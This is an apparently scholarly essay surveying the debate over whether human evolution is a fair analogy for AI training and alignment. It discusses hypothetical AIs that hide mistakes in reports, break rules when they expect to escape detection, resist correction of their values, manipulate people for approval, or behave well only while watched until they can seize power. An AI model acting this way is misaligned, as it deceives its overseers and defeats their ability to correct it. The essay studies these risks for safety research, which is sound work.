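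After training on text, a model is usually trained on human feedback. Pope and Belrose wrote that "we are the innate reward system" for AIs, which Byrnes found hard to interpret. He took their broader argument to be that the reward model stands in for human innate drives, which are simple enough for a large network to capture. He disagreed because the reward model learns what human adults prefer. An adult's sense of humour, for example, has little in common with the hormones and brain signals that he thinks make up the innate drive behind laughter. But he said he might well agree that reward models capture adult preferences, and those preferences are what the developers of most commercial assistants want.

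The feedback contains little information. A person's choice of the better of two answers carries at most one bit, so a million choices carry at most 125 kilobytes, a sixtieth of Yudkowsky's estimate for the wiring of the brain. Gradient descent can use these choices to adjust billions of parameters, but they can't describe human values in much detail, so most of the description has to come from the text.

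That may be enough, because picking out an idea a model already has takes far less information than building it from nothing. Choosing one of a thousand ready-made ideas requires only ten bits. In the assistant example, learning from text could give u a high starting value, and feedback that never separated help from approval would leave helping ahead. But human writing also contains plenty about flattery, deception and winning people's approval. A model that learns from it acquires the ideas of both helping people and winning their approval, and the feedback still has to distinguish them. Gyges concedes that the data's human origin is no evidence of how hard it is to train for good values, since many values that concern humans are bad for them.

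## How human values change within a lifetime

Critics who reject evolution as a model for AI training usually propose human learning instead, and ask how people's values relate to the experiences that formed them. Some defenders of the evolution analogy accept this model but argue that people also end up wanting something other than what shaped them.

### Why critics prefer human learning

Pope's main reason, which he gave in 2022, follows from his two-level account of evolution. If we already know how someone learns, what their brain registers as rewarding and what has happened to them, knowing the history of selection does not help us predict what they will value. Statisticians say that the nearer causes "screen off" the more distant one. Similarly, someone who has the recipe and has watched the cook follow it cannot better predict how the cake will taste by finding out how the author came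 to write the recipe.

Pope also gave practical reasons for drawing on human learning rather than evolution. Researchers can watch people learn today and run experiments, but they can only guess which pressures acted on our ancestors hundreds of thousands of years ago. People also differ in their genes and surroundings, so they provide a broader sample of learning processes than the evolution of one species does. Pope admitted that all humans together still cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, which limits what anyone can infer about AI from them.

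That limit is serious because people share most of their reward circuits. We can learn a lot from billions of lives about how experience changes a person, but much less about what a learner with different rewards would want. One reader asked Pope to imagine a snake with human intelligence that grows up in human society and attends chemistry classes. Pope agreed that the snake would probably learn very different values than a person with the same experiences. He explained that he gave evolution little weight because it does little to help us predict AI, not because he thinks genes contribute little to values.

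### Byrnes's comparison with computer code

Byrnes had already proposed the same replacement in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn to do more or less anything a person can. He illustrated the comparison with an agent that learns to play Pac-Man.

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The stored code for training and running the agent |
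| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution does not appear in the table because Byrnes gives its role to the engineers who write the code. He expects them to design the learning algorithm themselves, just as the builders of flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines. In his view, an automated search is most useful when a program takes little compute to run but is too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few simple principles.

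Byrnes predicted how engineers will build advanced AI, but he did not claim that they will build it safely. He compared this scenario with one in which an automated search discovers the learning algorithm, and wrote that he had "no idea" which would make safe AI easier. He expected very difficult problems with inner goals in both. In the hyperparameters objection, 1a3orn made much the same comparison and found it more reassuring.

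The bottom row of the table needs a qualification. The parameters of GPT-3, an early large language model, did not change while it answered a question. People keep learning as they think, and use what they learned in the first half of a problem to solve the second half. Byrnes wrote that a person without this ability would be like an amnesiac, and he thinks advanced AI may well keep learning as it thinks, as people do. If so, its values could keep changing after its release.

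### Two gaps between values and their causes

A pessimist can accept Byrnes's table and still find a mismatch. In one online exchange, a defender of the analogy compared evolution to the whole field of AI research, and learning within a lifetime to a training run. The defender pointed out that what people value differs from what would maximize their genetic fitness (the fitness gap) and from what would maximize the reward their brains produce over time (the reward gap). The defender expected both gaps to reappear in AI, with a system's values differing from those its makers intended and from what would earn the most reward in training.

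The gaps can occur separately. A couple who use contraception to enjoy sex without having a child depart from fitness but may still get plenty of reward. A father who turns down an intensely rewarding drug to look after his children gives up reward but serves his fitness.

A critic in the exchange replied that developers can keep both gaps small because they give an AI much more frequent feedback than evolution gave people and can build reward functions from large amounts of data about human values. The defender doubted that the difference in feedback was so large. If we measure fitness by a person's number of grandchildren, feedback takes about 50 years, while a large training run takes perhaps five months, a ratio of 120 to 1. The critic thought this ratio was far too low, since contraception and similar departures from fitness took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear. Even the shorter period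 gives a ratio of 24,000 to 1. Neither ratio measures how far a learner's values end up from its reward, and more frequent feedback would not necessarily make the learner value reward for its own sake.

### A person who refuses the drug

Suppose a doctor offers a mother a drug that would give her more reward over the rest of her life than anything else she could do. It would not harm her health, but she would stop caring about her daughter. Pope used a similar example, a button that produces the greatest possible reward but kills a family member the person loves, and expected most people not to press it. The mother refuses the drug too. She cannot be refusing it to get more reward in the long run, because we assumed that the drug gives her more.

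A simple model of learning with invented numbers explains her choice. Her brain gives each idea a value, V, and after each reward r it changes the value by the rule

new V = V + α(r − V)

where α is the speed of learning. Years of rewarding time with her daughter have given the idea of losing that bond a value of −30. The idea of intense pleasure has a value of 10. She has never taken the drug, so she judges it by the ideas it brings to mind, which add up to −20. Doing nothing scores 0, so she refuses.

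Now suppose somebody slips her a dose, and it produces a reward of 100. If α is 0.2, the value of taking the drug rises to −20 + 0.2 × 120 = 4, so she accepts the next time the doctor offers it.

Past rewards formed the mother's values, but she does not aim at reward. She acts on what those rewards taught her, and by refusing the drug she also prevents a future reward from changing her values. An optimist can find this encouraging, because an AI that had come to care about people might likewise refuse to seize control of its reward signal if that meant harming them. A pessimist can answer that the same mechanism would protect an unintended value. An AI that learned to care about the wrong thing early in training might avoid the experiences that would correct it, if it had some control over what it learned from.

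Pope accepts that the reward gap exists. He described humans as misaligned with their reward circuits and said he was not arguing that human learning shows that alignment is easy.

### Upbringing and history

Mowshowitz thought Pope's preferred comparison was a reason for concern. He replied that if each person is in effect a separate training run, as Pope holds, a system's values will depend heavily on the details of its data, its training conditions and its capabilities at the time. Developers keep changing all of these as they train more capable systems, and he asked why that should reassure anyone about the likely results. His argument gives a reason to expect varied results, but not necessarily bad ones, because people who control the details can also use them to improve the results.

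Yudkowsky and Soares make a historical version of the argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that a person's values depend on the arguments and experiences their society exposed them to, and therefore on which ideas happened to spread. Their main example is slavery. They say that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal status, helped end most of it. That belief may have spread because Christians felt obliged to convert distant peoples. They would like to think that humanity would have turned against slavery without it, but they do not think history happened that way. They add that nobody knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a deeply held universalist religion.

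For similar reasons, the pessimists deny that developers could simply raise an AI like a child. Another species would have reacted differently to each event in human history, and its history would have moved further and further from ours. The pessimists would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think such concern is much less likely to arise on its own in an AI.

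Opposition to slavery became widespread by one historical route, and we can't infer from it how many other routes would have led to the same result. Pessimists who argue from this history face the same difficulty as anyone who argues from a single case. An AI trained on human writing also receives the arguments against slavery without having to repeat the history behind them, though it might learn them without accepting them.

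### Reward, change and disagreement

People value things other than reward, their values change as they age, and different people value different things. These three facts are easy to confuse, but any of them could be true without the others. A monk who gives up pleasure at twenty and never wavers has stable values that differ from reward. A man who always does whatever he finds most rewarding may change his goals every year. Two sisters who each keep the same values for life may disagree about nearly everything.

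They would also cause different problems for an AI developer. If a system's values differ from its reward, high scores in training do not prove that it has the intended goal. If its values change over time, tests before release may not predict how it will behave a year later. And if values vary from one training run to the next, a company that gets a good result once may not get it again.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize how much values vary between people, which they consider a bad sign for engineers who need repeatable results. But they expect some disagreements to disappear once people learn more, as happened when legislators found out that leaded petrol was damaging children's brains. They also expect that a supermajority of people, given the choice, would prevent the death of all life on Earth, the outcome that pessimists fear most.

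People can also replace, add or refine values over time. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives an example of replacement, in which a woman who eats meat comes to believe that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. A man who values courage may come to value compassion as well. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may decide that it also rules out other ways of misleading people. Parents might be alarmed if their child replaced a value they had taught, but pleased if the child refined it.

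Ammann counts a change in values as genuine only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to support a strong state that keeps the peace. She argues that minds with limited knowledge cannot avoid such changes, because they sometimes face situations they have never considered and have to form an attitude to them. Her argument would also apply to an AI that faced situations its training did not cover.

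Ammann also considers the objection that only shallow values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because they think it contains chocolates will stop wanting the box when they find it empty, but will still want chocolate. She accepts that some values are more firmly fixed than others, but holds that even the deepest can change. For AI, the depth of the values that change matters more than the amount of change. A system that changed its plans every day in order to help people would cause less concern than one that changed its view of whether people matter.

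### The optimistic reading

The alignment researcher Alex Turner suggested to Pope that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. Almost every child soon learns what lollipops and other people are, so reward can easily lead children to value them, but it could not lead our ancestors to value fitness, a concept they lacked. On this account, people's values are related in an orderly way to what they have found rewarding, and Pope thinks this relationship is a better guide to AI than the mismatch between human values and fitness.

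Pope gave the example of someone who grew up with dogs and showed affection for them. He thinks this person probably does not want a future without dogs and would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining enormous power. He allowed that the result might depend on the person, since many people with such power would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. The example opposes Soares's forecast that good behaviour will fail when abilities suddenly increase. But nobody has observed a person with such power, so Pope's claim is a prediction, much like TekhneMakre's forecast that people will abandon DNA.

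Some values are harder to trace to rewards. One reader mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care about not wasting the enormous potential of the far future, although nothing in his own life could have rewarded him for achieving that. The reply was that such concerns arose through thousands of years of cultural development, and that developers could give them to an AI by training it to imitate the human thinking behind them. Such training may work, but this explanation weakens the claim of an orderly relationship between rewards and values, because someone who knew only what children find rewarding would have had great trouble predicting Bostrom's concerns.

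In a discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values*, one participant worried that similar evolutionary pressures could produce many sets of values. Each might do equally well under those pressures, yet a world ideal by one set could be nearly worthless by another. A supporter of Pope's approach answered that they and Pope wanted to understand how values form in a person and recreate the important part of that process in an AI, not to imitate evolution and hope for the best.

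Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* offers similar hope, based on Byrnes's division of the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what it learns. On this view, if researchers understood how the steering subsystem guides the learning subsystem, they might be able to guide an AI in the same way.

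### Byrnes on social drives

Byrnes has tried to work out what the steering subsystem contains. In *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, both from 2025, he proposed that a single circuit deep in the brain produces several kinds of social reward. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to see friends happy and unpleasant to see them suffer. Another, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us. The circuit is hypothetical, and as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet identified some of the groups of neurons it requires.

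Byrnes argues that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. On this view, a mother still loves her daughter because the girl's happiness still rewards her, not just because it did so years ago. This is a problem for optimists who rely on upbringing, because a good upbringing might have little lasting effect on an AI that kept learning from rewards but had no counterpart to sympathy.

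Sympathy is unreliable even in people. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant to watch, we can feel better by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the person is an enemy, or no longer seeing them as a person. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. His explanation is compatible with the religious history that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since a belief that everyone is equal before God could change whom people see as fully human.

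Approval Reward affects which of their desires people endorse. They can get it just by imagining how they look to someone they admire, and Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends praise the outdoors, he will probably see the walk as what he really wants and the book as a lapse, or the reverse if they praise learning. Byrnes says this also influences what people would change about themselves if they could. So the mother may refuse the drug partly because she would be ashamed to take it. Her pride in refusing gives her a little reward, which narrows the reward gap slightly, but the drug would still have given her more.

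Pessimists often argue that a capable agent will try to keep its present goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it later wants something else. Byrnes points out that people are happy for their goals to change as they grow older, and he thinks Approval Reward explains why. This is evidence that capable agents don't always try to preserve their goals, but it helps with AI only if developers can build in something similar.

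A reader of Byrnes's follow-up, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, asked whether an AI with Approval Reward might modify itself to get more reward, or trick people into approving of it. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" of this kind, but no proof that the idea would fail. He thinks people want approval for its own sake partly because they plan poorly. If they saw approval only as a means to something else, they would often forget or not bother to seek it. An AI that planned better could seek approval when it was useful and ignore it the rest of the time.

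Byrnes is still revising his theory. In June 2026 he added a notice to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it and recommending the two essays on social drives instead. His work gives pessimists a plausible reason why kindness might not arise in an AI by itself. Optimists can use it as a research programme, but it has not yet produced a method.

### What evidence from adults would help

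A reader of Ammann's essay suggested polling people at various ages to find out whether their values change. That would measure how much values change but not why. A more useful study would follow the same adults through a lasting change in what they are rewarded for. It might follow, for example, people who moved at thirty from a community that admired generosity to one that mocked it. If most were still about as generous twenty years later, the result would support Pope's view that values formed in one setting survive in another. If most soon adopted their new neighbours' values, the result would support Byrnes's view that desires follow current rewards, and would give developers a reason to worry about any AI that keeps learning after release.

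If the emigrants stayed generous, they might have kept what their upbringing taught them, or inborn sympathy might have gone on rewarding generosity in both places. Studies of identical twins raised in different families could help show which explanation is right. Byrnes, citing research on heritability, thinks that adults in the same culture generally differ in personality because their innate drives differ in strength. People try many ways of behaving throughout life and keep the ones that feel right to them. If separated twins usually end up with similar values, inborn rewards probably have a strong influence on values, and a good upbringing would do less for an AI that lacked those rewards. If the twins differ almost as much as strangers do, experience matters more, and optimists have a stronger case.

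Pope's example of the dog lover concerns power, and researchers could also study how power affects values. They could compare politicians who narrowly won high office with those who narrowly lost, and check whether the winners' sympathies changed more over the following years. Little change would be only modest evidence against the forecast that values fail as abilities grow, because an elected politician still depends on other people and a superintelligent AI might not. Stability is also reassuring only when the values are good, since a person who learned cruelty as a child and stayed cruel for life would be as stable as the dog lover.

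## Engineers who choose, test and correct

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can look ahead and correct their mistakes, so some critics prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding, in which people choose which plants or animals reproduce.

### Breeding for friendliness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape what a machine learns. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks their descendants would quite likely have both traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly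 break down only far beyond present human abilities.

Christiano's forecast is more tentative than Soares's, but he still expects the method to fail at some point, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. The point at which it fails matters because if systems stay friendly until they are somewhat more capable than people, they could help make their successors safe.

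An earlier forum comment on Christiano's views explains the case more fully. Evolution did nothing to keep behaviour on target in new situations, so it resembles a developer who uses present methods and takes no precautions. Even a fairly lazy developer would include training cases in which the intended goal and rival goals call for different actions, and cases in which the system seems to be unobserved. The commenter adds that docility is an easier target than fitness, because it does not require an animal to care about one precise and complicated thing. Someone who replied accepted that this weakens the analogy, and said that safety researchers on both sides already agreed that engineering of a kind evolution never did could produce safe AI, but disagreed about what kind and how much.

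A later post on LessWrong, written in response to the 2025 book, applies the comparison to dogs. Breeders selected wolves for behaving well in the surroundings people gave them, not for spreading their genes in every possible environment. AI developers similarly choose the text and tasks they train a model on. The post reports that human faces trigger a strong oxytocin response in dogs (oxytocin is a hormone involved in bonding), and that dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

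The post argues that gradient descent should do better than a breeder, who has to wait for a useful mutation or a new combination of genes. Unlike a dog, which has no concept of the ideal companion, a language model can describe one in detail. Human learning is a less hopeful comparison in one respect, because the brain's rewards are fixed and people can find cruelty, cheating and lying rewarding, whereas developers can choose what to reward. The post overstates this as complete control, since a company may choose a measure that fails to capture what it wants. The post does concede that a superintelligent dog might replace us with owners it liked better.

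Dogs are good evidence that people can breed animals to treat them well, but weaker evidence about AI, because a dog does not know which behaviour will lead a breeder to choose it. Christiano himself thinks that, at some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all do well in training, because doing well would preserve their influence. His optimism about breeding therefore applies better to systems that do not reason about their own training than to systems that do.

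*The Selfish Machine* uses the comparison with domestication to answer a different evolutionary argument. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition among AIs would favour selfish ones, as natural selection usually does. The paper replies that a process becomes less typical of natural selection as intelligent planners direct more of it. Companies could select AIs for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market, although the comparison would fail if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The paper sets aside the separate argument that an AI might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, a problem that breeders of docile AIs would also have to address.

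### Traits nobody was selecting

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the breeding comparison with the colour of tigers, while stressing that Yudkowsky and Soares had not approved the argument. A tiger's prey cannot easily distinguish orange from green, so an orange coat hides the tiger from them even though it looks bright to people. Selection acted on how the coat looked to prey and left its appearance to other observers free to vary. Similarly, training controls only the features of an AI that affect its performance on the tests, and the other features might later turn out to matter.

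The staff member also mentioned pugs and bulldogs, which have trouble breathing. Breeders got this result even though they started from a familiar animal and had a clear idea of what they wanted. AI developers have no such familiar starting point, so the staff member expects them to encounter more surprises, in more respects.

Pugs are a better example than tigers, because nobody chose the colour of tigers. But anyone can hear a pug struggling to breathe, and people kept breeding them, mainly because they cared more about other things. AI companies might do the same. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time.

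The tiger example did not persuade the critic who had raised the breeding objection. The critic pointed out that developers can train a network on billions of examples of what they want, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak English the way language models do. The critic also thought the argument left out neural networks' bias towards simple solutions. The staff member accepted that the bias was real but doubted that it was strong enough to remove the problem, and thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed to know how to do this safely.

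### MacAskill's list

The philosopher Will MacAskill set out the engineers' advantages in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He considers evolution a fine analogy for the claim that a system in unfamiliar situations doesn't automatically do what its training was for, and a bad one for conveying how difficult alignment is. His basic objection is that evolution was not trying, in any meaningful sense, to make creatures that would maximize fitness in new surroundings. Developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He also lists four things that developers can do and evolution could not:

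- observe an AI in many environments, including ones they have chosen in order to provoke bad behaviour
- shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout training, instead of picking among minds that grew from random genomes
- use interpretability tools, which give at least a partial view of what happens inside a network
- train away any general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely

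In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He uses the analogy to illustrate that the link between the training target and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is "complex and contingent by default". He also takes from it that engineers will find plenty of shallow repairs that look convincing and then fail under pressure. His example is a model whose developers work hard to keep its behaviour within limits, but the limits fail when users switch to Portuguese.

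Human evolution supports the claim about complexity but not the one about shallow repairs, because nobody was trying to repair us. Bensinger also makes the argument without mentioning evolution. He says that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that balance one another while it is succeeding. He says present AI systems show signs of such drives, some of them very strange, and that companies suppress the resulting misbehaviour without finding its causes, which they understand poorly. Researchers can directly check the claims about present systems and repairs, and MacAskill's list is relevant to both.

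### Gillen's reconstruction of chapter 4

Jeremy Gillen, who defends the analogy, argued that MacAskill had left out most of the argument in chapter 4 of the book. He admitted that the review had at first convinced him that the analogy was a bad argument, but after spending a day working out the best version he could, he decided it was still valid. The book uses the word "complications" for odd effects that training has on the preferences it produces. Gillen arranged the chapter's claims about complications in the following order. The middle column gives an assessment of how far human evolution supports each claim.

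| Claim | Support from human evolution | Conclusion so far |
|---|---|---|
| Even one training run affects preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well | Yes, as one real example | Alignment is not trivial, and fools should not attempt it |
| Some complications are hard to detect | Little | |
| Some complications are hard to repair | None | Alignment has some intermediate level of difficulty |
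| Some affect behaviour only after much deliberation and learning | Some | |
| Some appear only after the AI reflects on itself and corrects itself | A little | |
| Some appear only after AIs have built new AIs | None | Removing every complication is unrealistically difficult with anything like present understanding |

Gillen uses the analogy only for the claim in the top row, where the book also relies on examples from AI systems. He notes that the chapter gives a few examples of complications that are hard to detect, but no evidence that they are hard to repair. He added the intermediate conclusion himself.

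Human history also gives some support to the claim that complications can appear late. People could make sucralose only after a great deal of accumulated learning, and reflection can change what people want, as in Ammann's example of the new vegetarian. But the human case provides almost no evidence about how hard complications are to detect or repair, because evolution wasn't trying to do either.

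Gillen thinks MacAskill's list does not address the claim in the top row, about how predictable a single run's results are. Tests and interpretability tools are ways to detect complications, and fine-grained shaping and training against the desire for power are ways to repair them. Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of language models described in the book is enough to show that current techniques do neither well. He also complains that MacAskill ignores the complications that appear late, although the book's strong conclusion depends on them.

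A critic in the discussion that followed thought very few readers would take the book this way. By a single training run, Gillen meant gradient descent on a set of training data, without anyone looking at the results and making adjustments. Companies do make such adjustments, and the critic said that if the argument applied only to the narrower process, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how it applied to what companies do. The critic could not remember the book dealing carefully with what happens when developers examine intermediate results and change their approach. The critic added that the book did not distinguish consistently between one run and the whole of development, so it seemed unfair to hold MacAskill to that distinction.

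The critic also denied that a reviewer has to restate every premise. If a book replies to an objection and the reviewer finds the reply weak, the reviewer can reasonably say that the book's argument does not establish its conclusion.

Gillen could not remember the book discussing intermediate results either, but he did not think a general audience needed it to, because a reader who accepts that strange goals are difficult to understand from behaviour, and that repairs often fail to carry over to new situations, can work out what will happen when developers examine a system and adjust it. He also thought most readers would notice that the analogy needs other premises if someone pointed them to the passage where the book says that, if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions, it would be claiming only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

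At least one reviewer described the analogy in modest terms, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AIs trained for helpfulness and honesty "could" still develop strange goals. The review also links the analogy to the authors' prediction that companies will struggle to steer superintelligent AI, so it partly supports both sides.

Gillen is right that the strong conclusion needs premises beyond the analogy, and that MacAskill left out some of them. But Gillen's answer about intermediate results assumes that detection and repair work badly, which MacAskill disputes. Evidence about AI systems will have to settle that disagreement.

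### From few options to many

A later contributor to the same discussion argued that evolution is still a better comparison than breeding, because breeding leaves out the most important change. Technology gave people far more options than their ancestors had, including the power to remake their surroundings, and some of these options satisfied the old desires without spreading anyone's genes. Dogs have never gone through such a change or had the chance to take over from their owners. An AI might go through a similar change if it stopped being an assistant in a chat window and became able to take control and run its own technology.

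The contributor considered it "essentially guaranteed" that such an AI would find better ways to satisfy its preferences outside human control. This assumes that its preferences don't match people's wishes. Having more options makes such a mismatch more dangerous, but not more likely. Suppose an AI ranks its options by a preference unrelated to human wishes, and people approve of only one option. The chance that the approved option ranks first falls from one in two with two options to one in 1,000 with 1,000 options. But if the AI strongly dislikes acting against people's wishes, the other 999 options may all rank below the approved one.

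It is hard to find out in advance which kind of AI one has. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction "Before", and the period when it could do so "After". Developers need methods that work After but can test them only Before. They compare this to deciding whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up or deny him the real job. You would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

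Developers might instead trick an AI into believing that it had a decisive weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about. They add that hearing about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of the supplement, they say that AIs can already tell in many circumstances when they are being tested. They also think reality is hard to imitate because it is large and detailed enough to contain a plausible account of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than the AI runs on.

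The pessimists concede that a good enough theory of how an AI thinks might help. Researchers could use it to read the AI's mind, or to design a test that puts the AI in nearly the same state of mind as having real power would. But the theory would be untested in the situation that matters, and the AI's mind might change a great deal as it became superintelligent. The pessimists compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for ordinary purposes but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Before anyone had a better theory, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

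Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters, but he rejects the claim that researchers can learn nothing useful from experiments beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Christiano has argued that researchers can test many of the things a safety method depends on. If a method works only when a model can't tell tests from real use, they can measure whether the model can tell them apart. If a method requires understanding a model's internal workings, they can check whether they understand those of weaker models. He also thinks they can study in advance how AIs might behave well just to deceive their developers.

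Experiments like these cannot reproduce the decisive situation, but they can improve the theory used to predict what will happen in it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that engineers with a solid understanding of their work, such as the designers of space probes, sometimes succeed on the first try. Their argument is therefore a good reason to demand much better theory before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it does not show that experiments on weaker systems could never provide that theory.

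### Giving an AI power gradually

Perhaps developers could avoid a single leap from Before to After. Christiano doesn't see why any foreseeable way of building AI would require methods that work at low intelligence to carry over suddenly to high intelligence. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence grows, and they could also increase its autonomy gradually. A company might let an AI spend $100 without approval, then $1,000, and later let it run a small department, checking for problems at each stage.

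Bensinger answers with the example of a general who receives only one new soldier a day. The general will still have enough soldiers for a successful coup one day, and his behaviour until that day is not a reliable guide to what he will do then. An AI would be harder to predict than the general, because its mind would probably change along with its resources.

A hypothetical example shows how much gradual increases might help against an AI that behaves like the general. Suppose a system breaks its rules whenever it thinks it has a better than 50% chance of getting away with it. Its developers watch it closely at first, so the true chance is 30%, and it can commit only small offences, such as hiding a mistake in a report. Its estimates are normally distributed around the true chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In 1,000 opportunities it will offend about 23 times, and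 the developers will catch about 16 of the offences.

The developers then train the system until it stops breaking the rules. The training may have removed its willingness to break them, or it may only have improved its estimates of the chance of escaping detection, so that their errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its record will be clean in either case. If the developers now relax their supervision and the chance of escaping detection jumps to 60%, a system that only estimates better will break the rules almost every time. If they relax it in small steps, the chance will at some point reach 45%, where that system will break the rules about six times in 1,000 opportunities and the developers will catch about three. Relaxing supervision gradually therefore provides a warning that relaxing it suddenly doesn't, but a company in a hurry might overlook three cases in 1,000,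 or respond with more of the same training.

Unlike the general, people didn't hide what they wanted. They ate honey, then refined sugar, then artificial sweeteners, and an observer could have seen their liking for sweetness at every stage. If an AI's unintended goal is this visible, increasing its autonomy gradually would give developers a good chance of noticing the goal while mistakes would still do little harm. Gradual increases therefore weaken the argument from human evolution more than they weaken the argument about an AI that waits for its opportunity. That second argument needs other support, because human history contains no example of a species concealing its goals from the process that shaped it.

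MacAskill, who puts the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, also expects AIs to help with the later steps. He thinks the question is whether people can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether people and that AI together can align or control the next one, and so on. Dividing AI development into steps does not by itself reduce the risk. If one large jump has a 60% chance of success, and each of ten small steps has a 95% chance, the chance of getting through all ten is still 60%. It rises to 78% if people catch and correct half of the failures before they do harm.

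Bensinger doubts that weaker AIs would help much. He thinks an AI that cannot notice its own unintended drives is probably not smart enough to do alignment research, and that people working with such AIs would mislead themselves. He added that pessimists consider present alignment work relevant but insufficient. MacAskill replied that they would then have to explain how they can be so confident that it will remain insufficient, even with help from nearly human-level AIs and whatever extra time people gain.

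## How the defences changed from 2007 to 2026

Pessimists only later had to argue about what engineers can detect and repair. In 2007, Yudkowsky used natural selection to explain why people want so many different things, and readers could judge his explanation without knowing how companies train AI. In 2022, Soares used the analogy to forecast that an AI's good behaviour will fail as its abilities leap ahead. Hubinger and colleagues had offered a more modest version of this argument in 2019. Soares's forecast required evolution and AI training to be alike in some important way, so critics began to examine how similar they are.

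By 2023 defenders were claiming less. Mowshowitz argued against Pope that human evolution is at least some evidence about AI, and later agreed that nobody should cite it if evolution was bound to turn out as it did. In 2024 the fictional pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* granted that natural selection and gradient descent differ but denied that the differences affected his conclusions. The 2025 book put the analogy beside examples from AI systems, and Gillen's reconstruction of chapter 4 uses the analogy to support only one of several premises. *You Don't Get What You Train For*, the supplement's index page for that chapter, lists the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers "implicitly".

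### An argument that does not mention evolution

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book against a review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who complained that it relied on evolution instead of giving detailed arguments and mostly ignored how evolution differs from reinforcement learning. Harms agrees that the main text does not explore those differences exhaustively. But he thinks the book does give simple arguments, and that it discusses evolution at length because newcomers find an intuitive example more useful.

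He points to an example in the supplement that doesn't involve natural selection, in which an AI learns to paint a barn red. The AI may come to care about red barns, but it may instead come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its trainers, since all of these accompanied the painting.

Harms accepts the most important difference on the reviewer's list, which is that people can foresee new situations and prepare an AI for them. Pope had made a related point in *My Objections*, that selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalize any behaviour they dislike. Harms replies that developers may lack the foresight to train an AI for technologies nobody has invented yet, though he allows that varied enough training might prepare it for them. He imagines a person who uploads their mind to a computer and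 then edits it until they want only to work as an accountant. He thinks almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it for such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. The comparison is not quite fair, because a language model has at least read what people have written about addiction, consent and changes of character, though it may not apply those ideas well.

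Elsewhere, Harms thinks the analogy is closer than the reviewer allowed. The reviewer had asked which AI behaviour corresponds to liking sex. In reply, Harms lists habits that accompany good answers in training but would make bad ultimate goals, including politeness, ending a response with a question and telling people what they want to hear. He also notes that reinforcement learning, like natural selection, rewards behaviour regardless of the beliefs behind it.

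| Period | What defenders used the analogy for | What they conceded | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Explaining why human values are complex | | An account of how separate drives arose |
| 2022 | Forecasting that an AI's good behaviour will fail | Engineers who foresee the problem have better chances than selection had | The forecast about AI |
| 2023 | Partial evidence about AI | An outcome that was bound to happen is not evidence | The argument from a world where humans pursue fitness |
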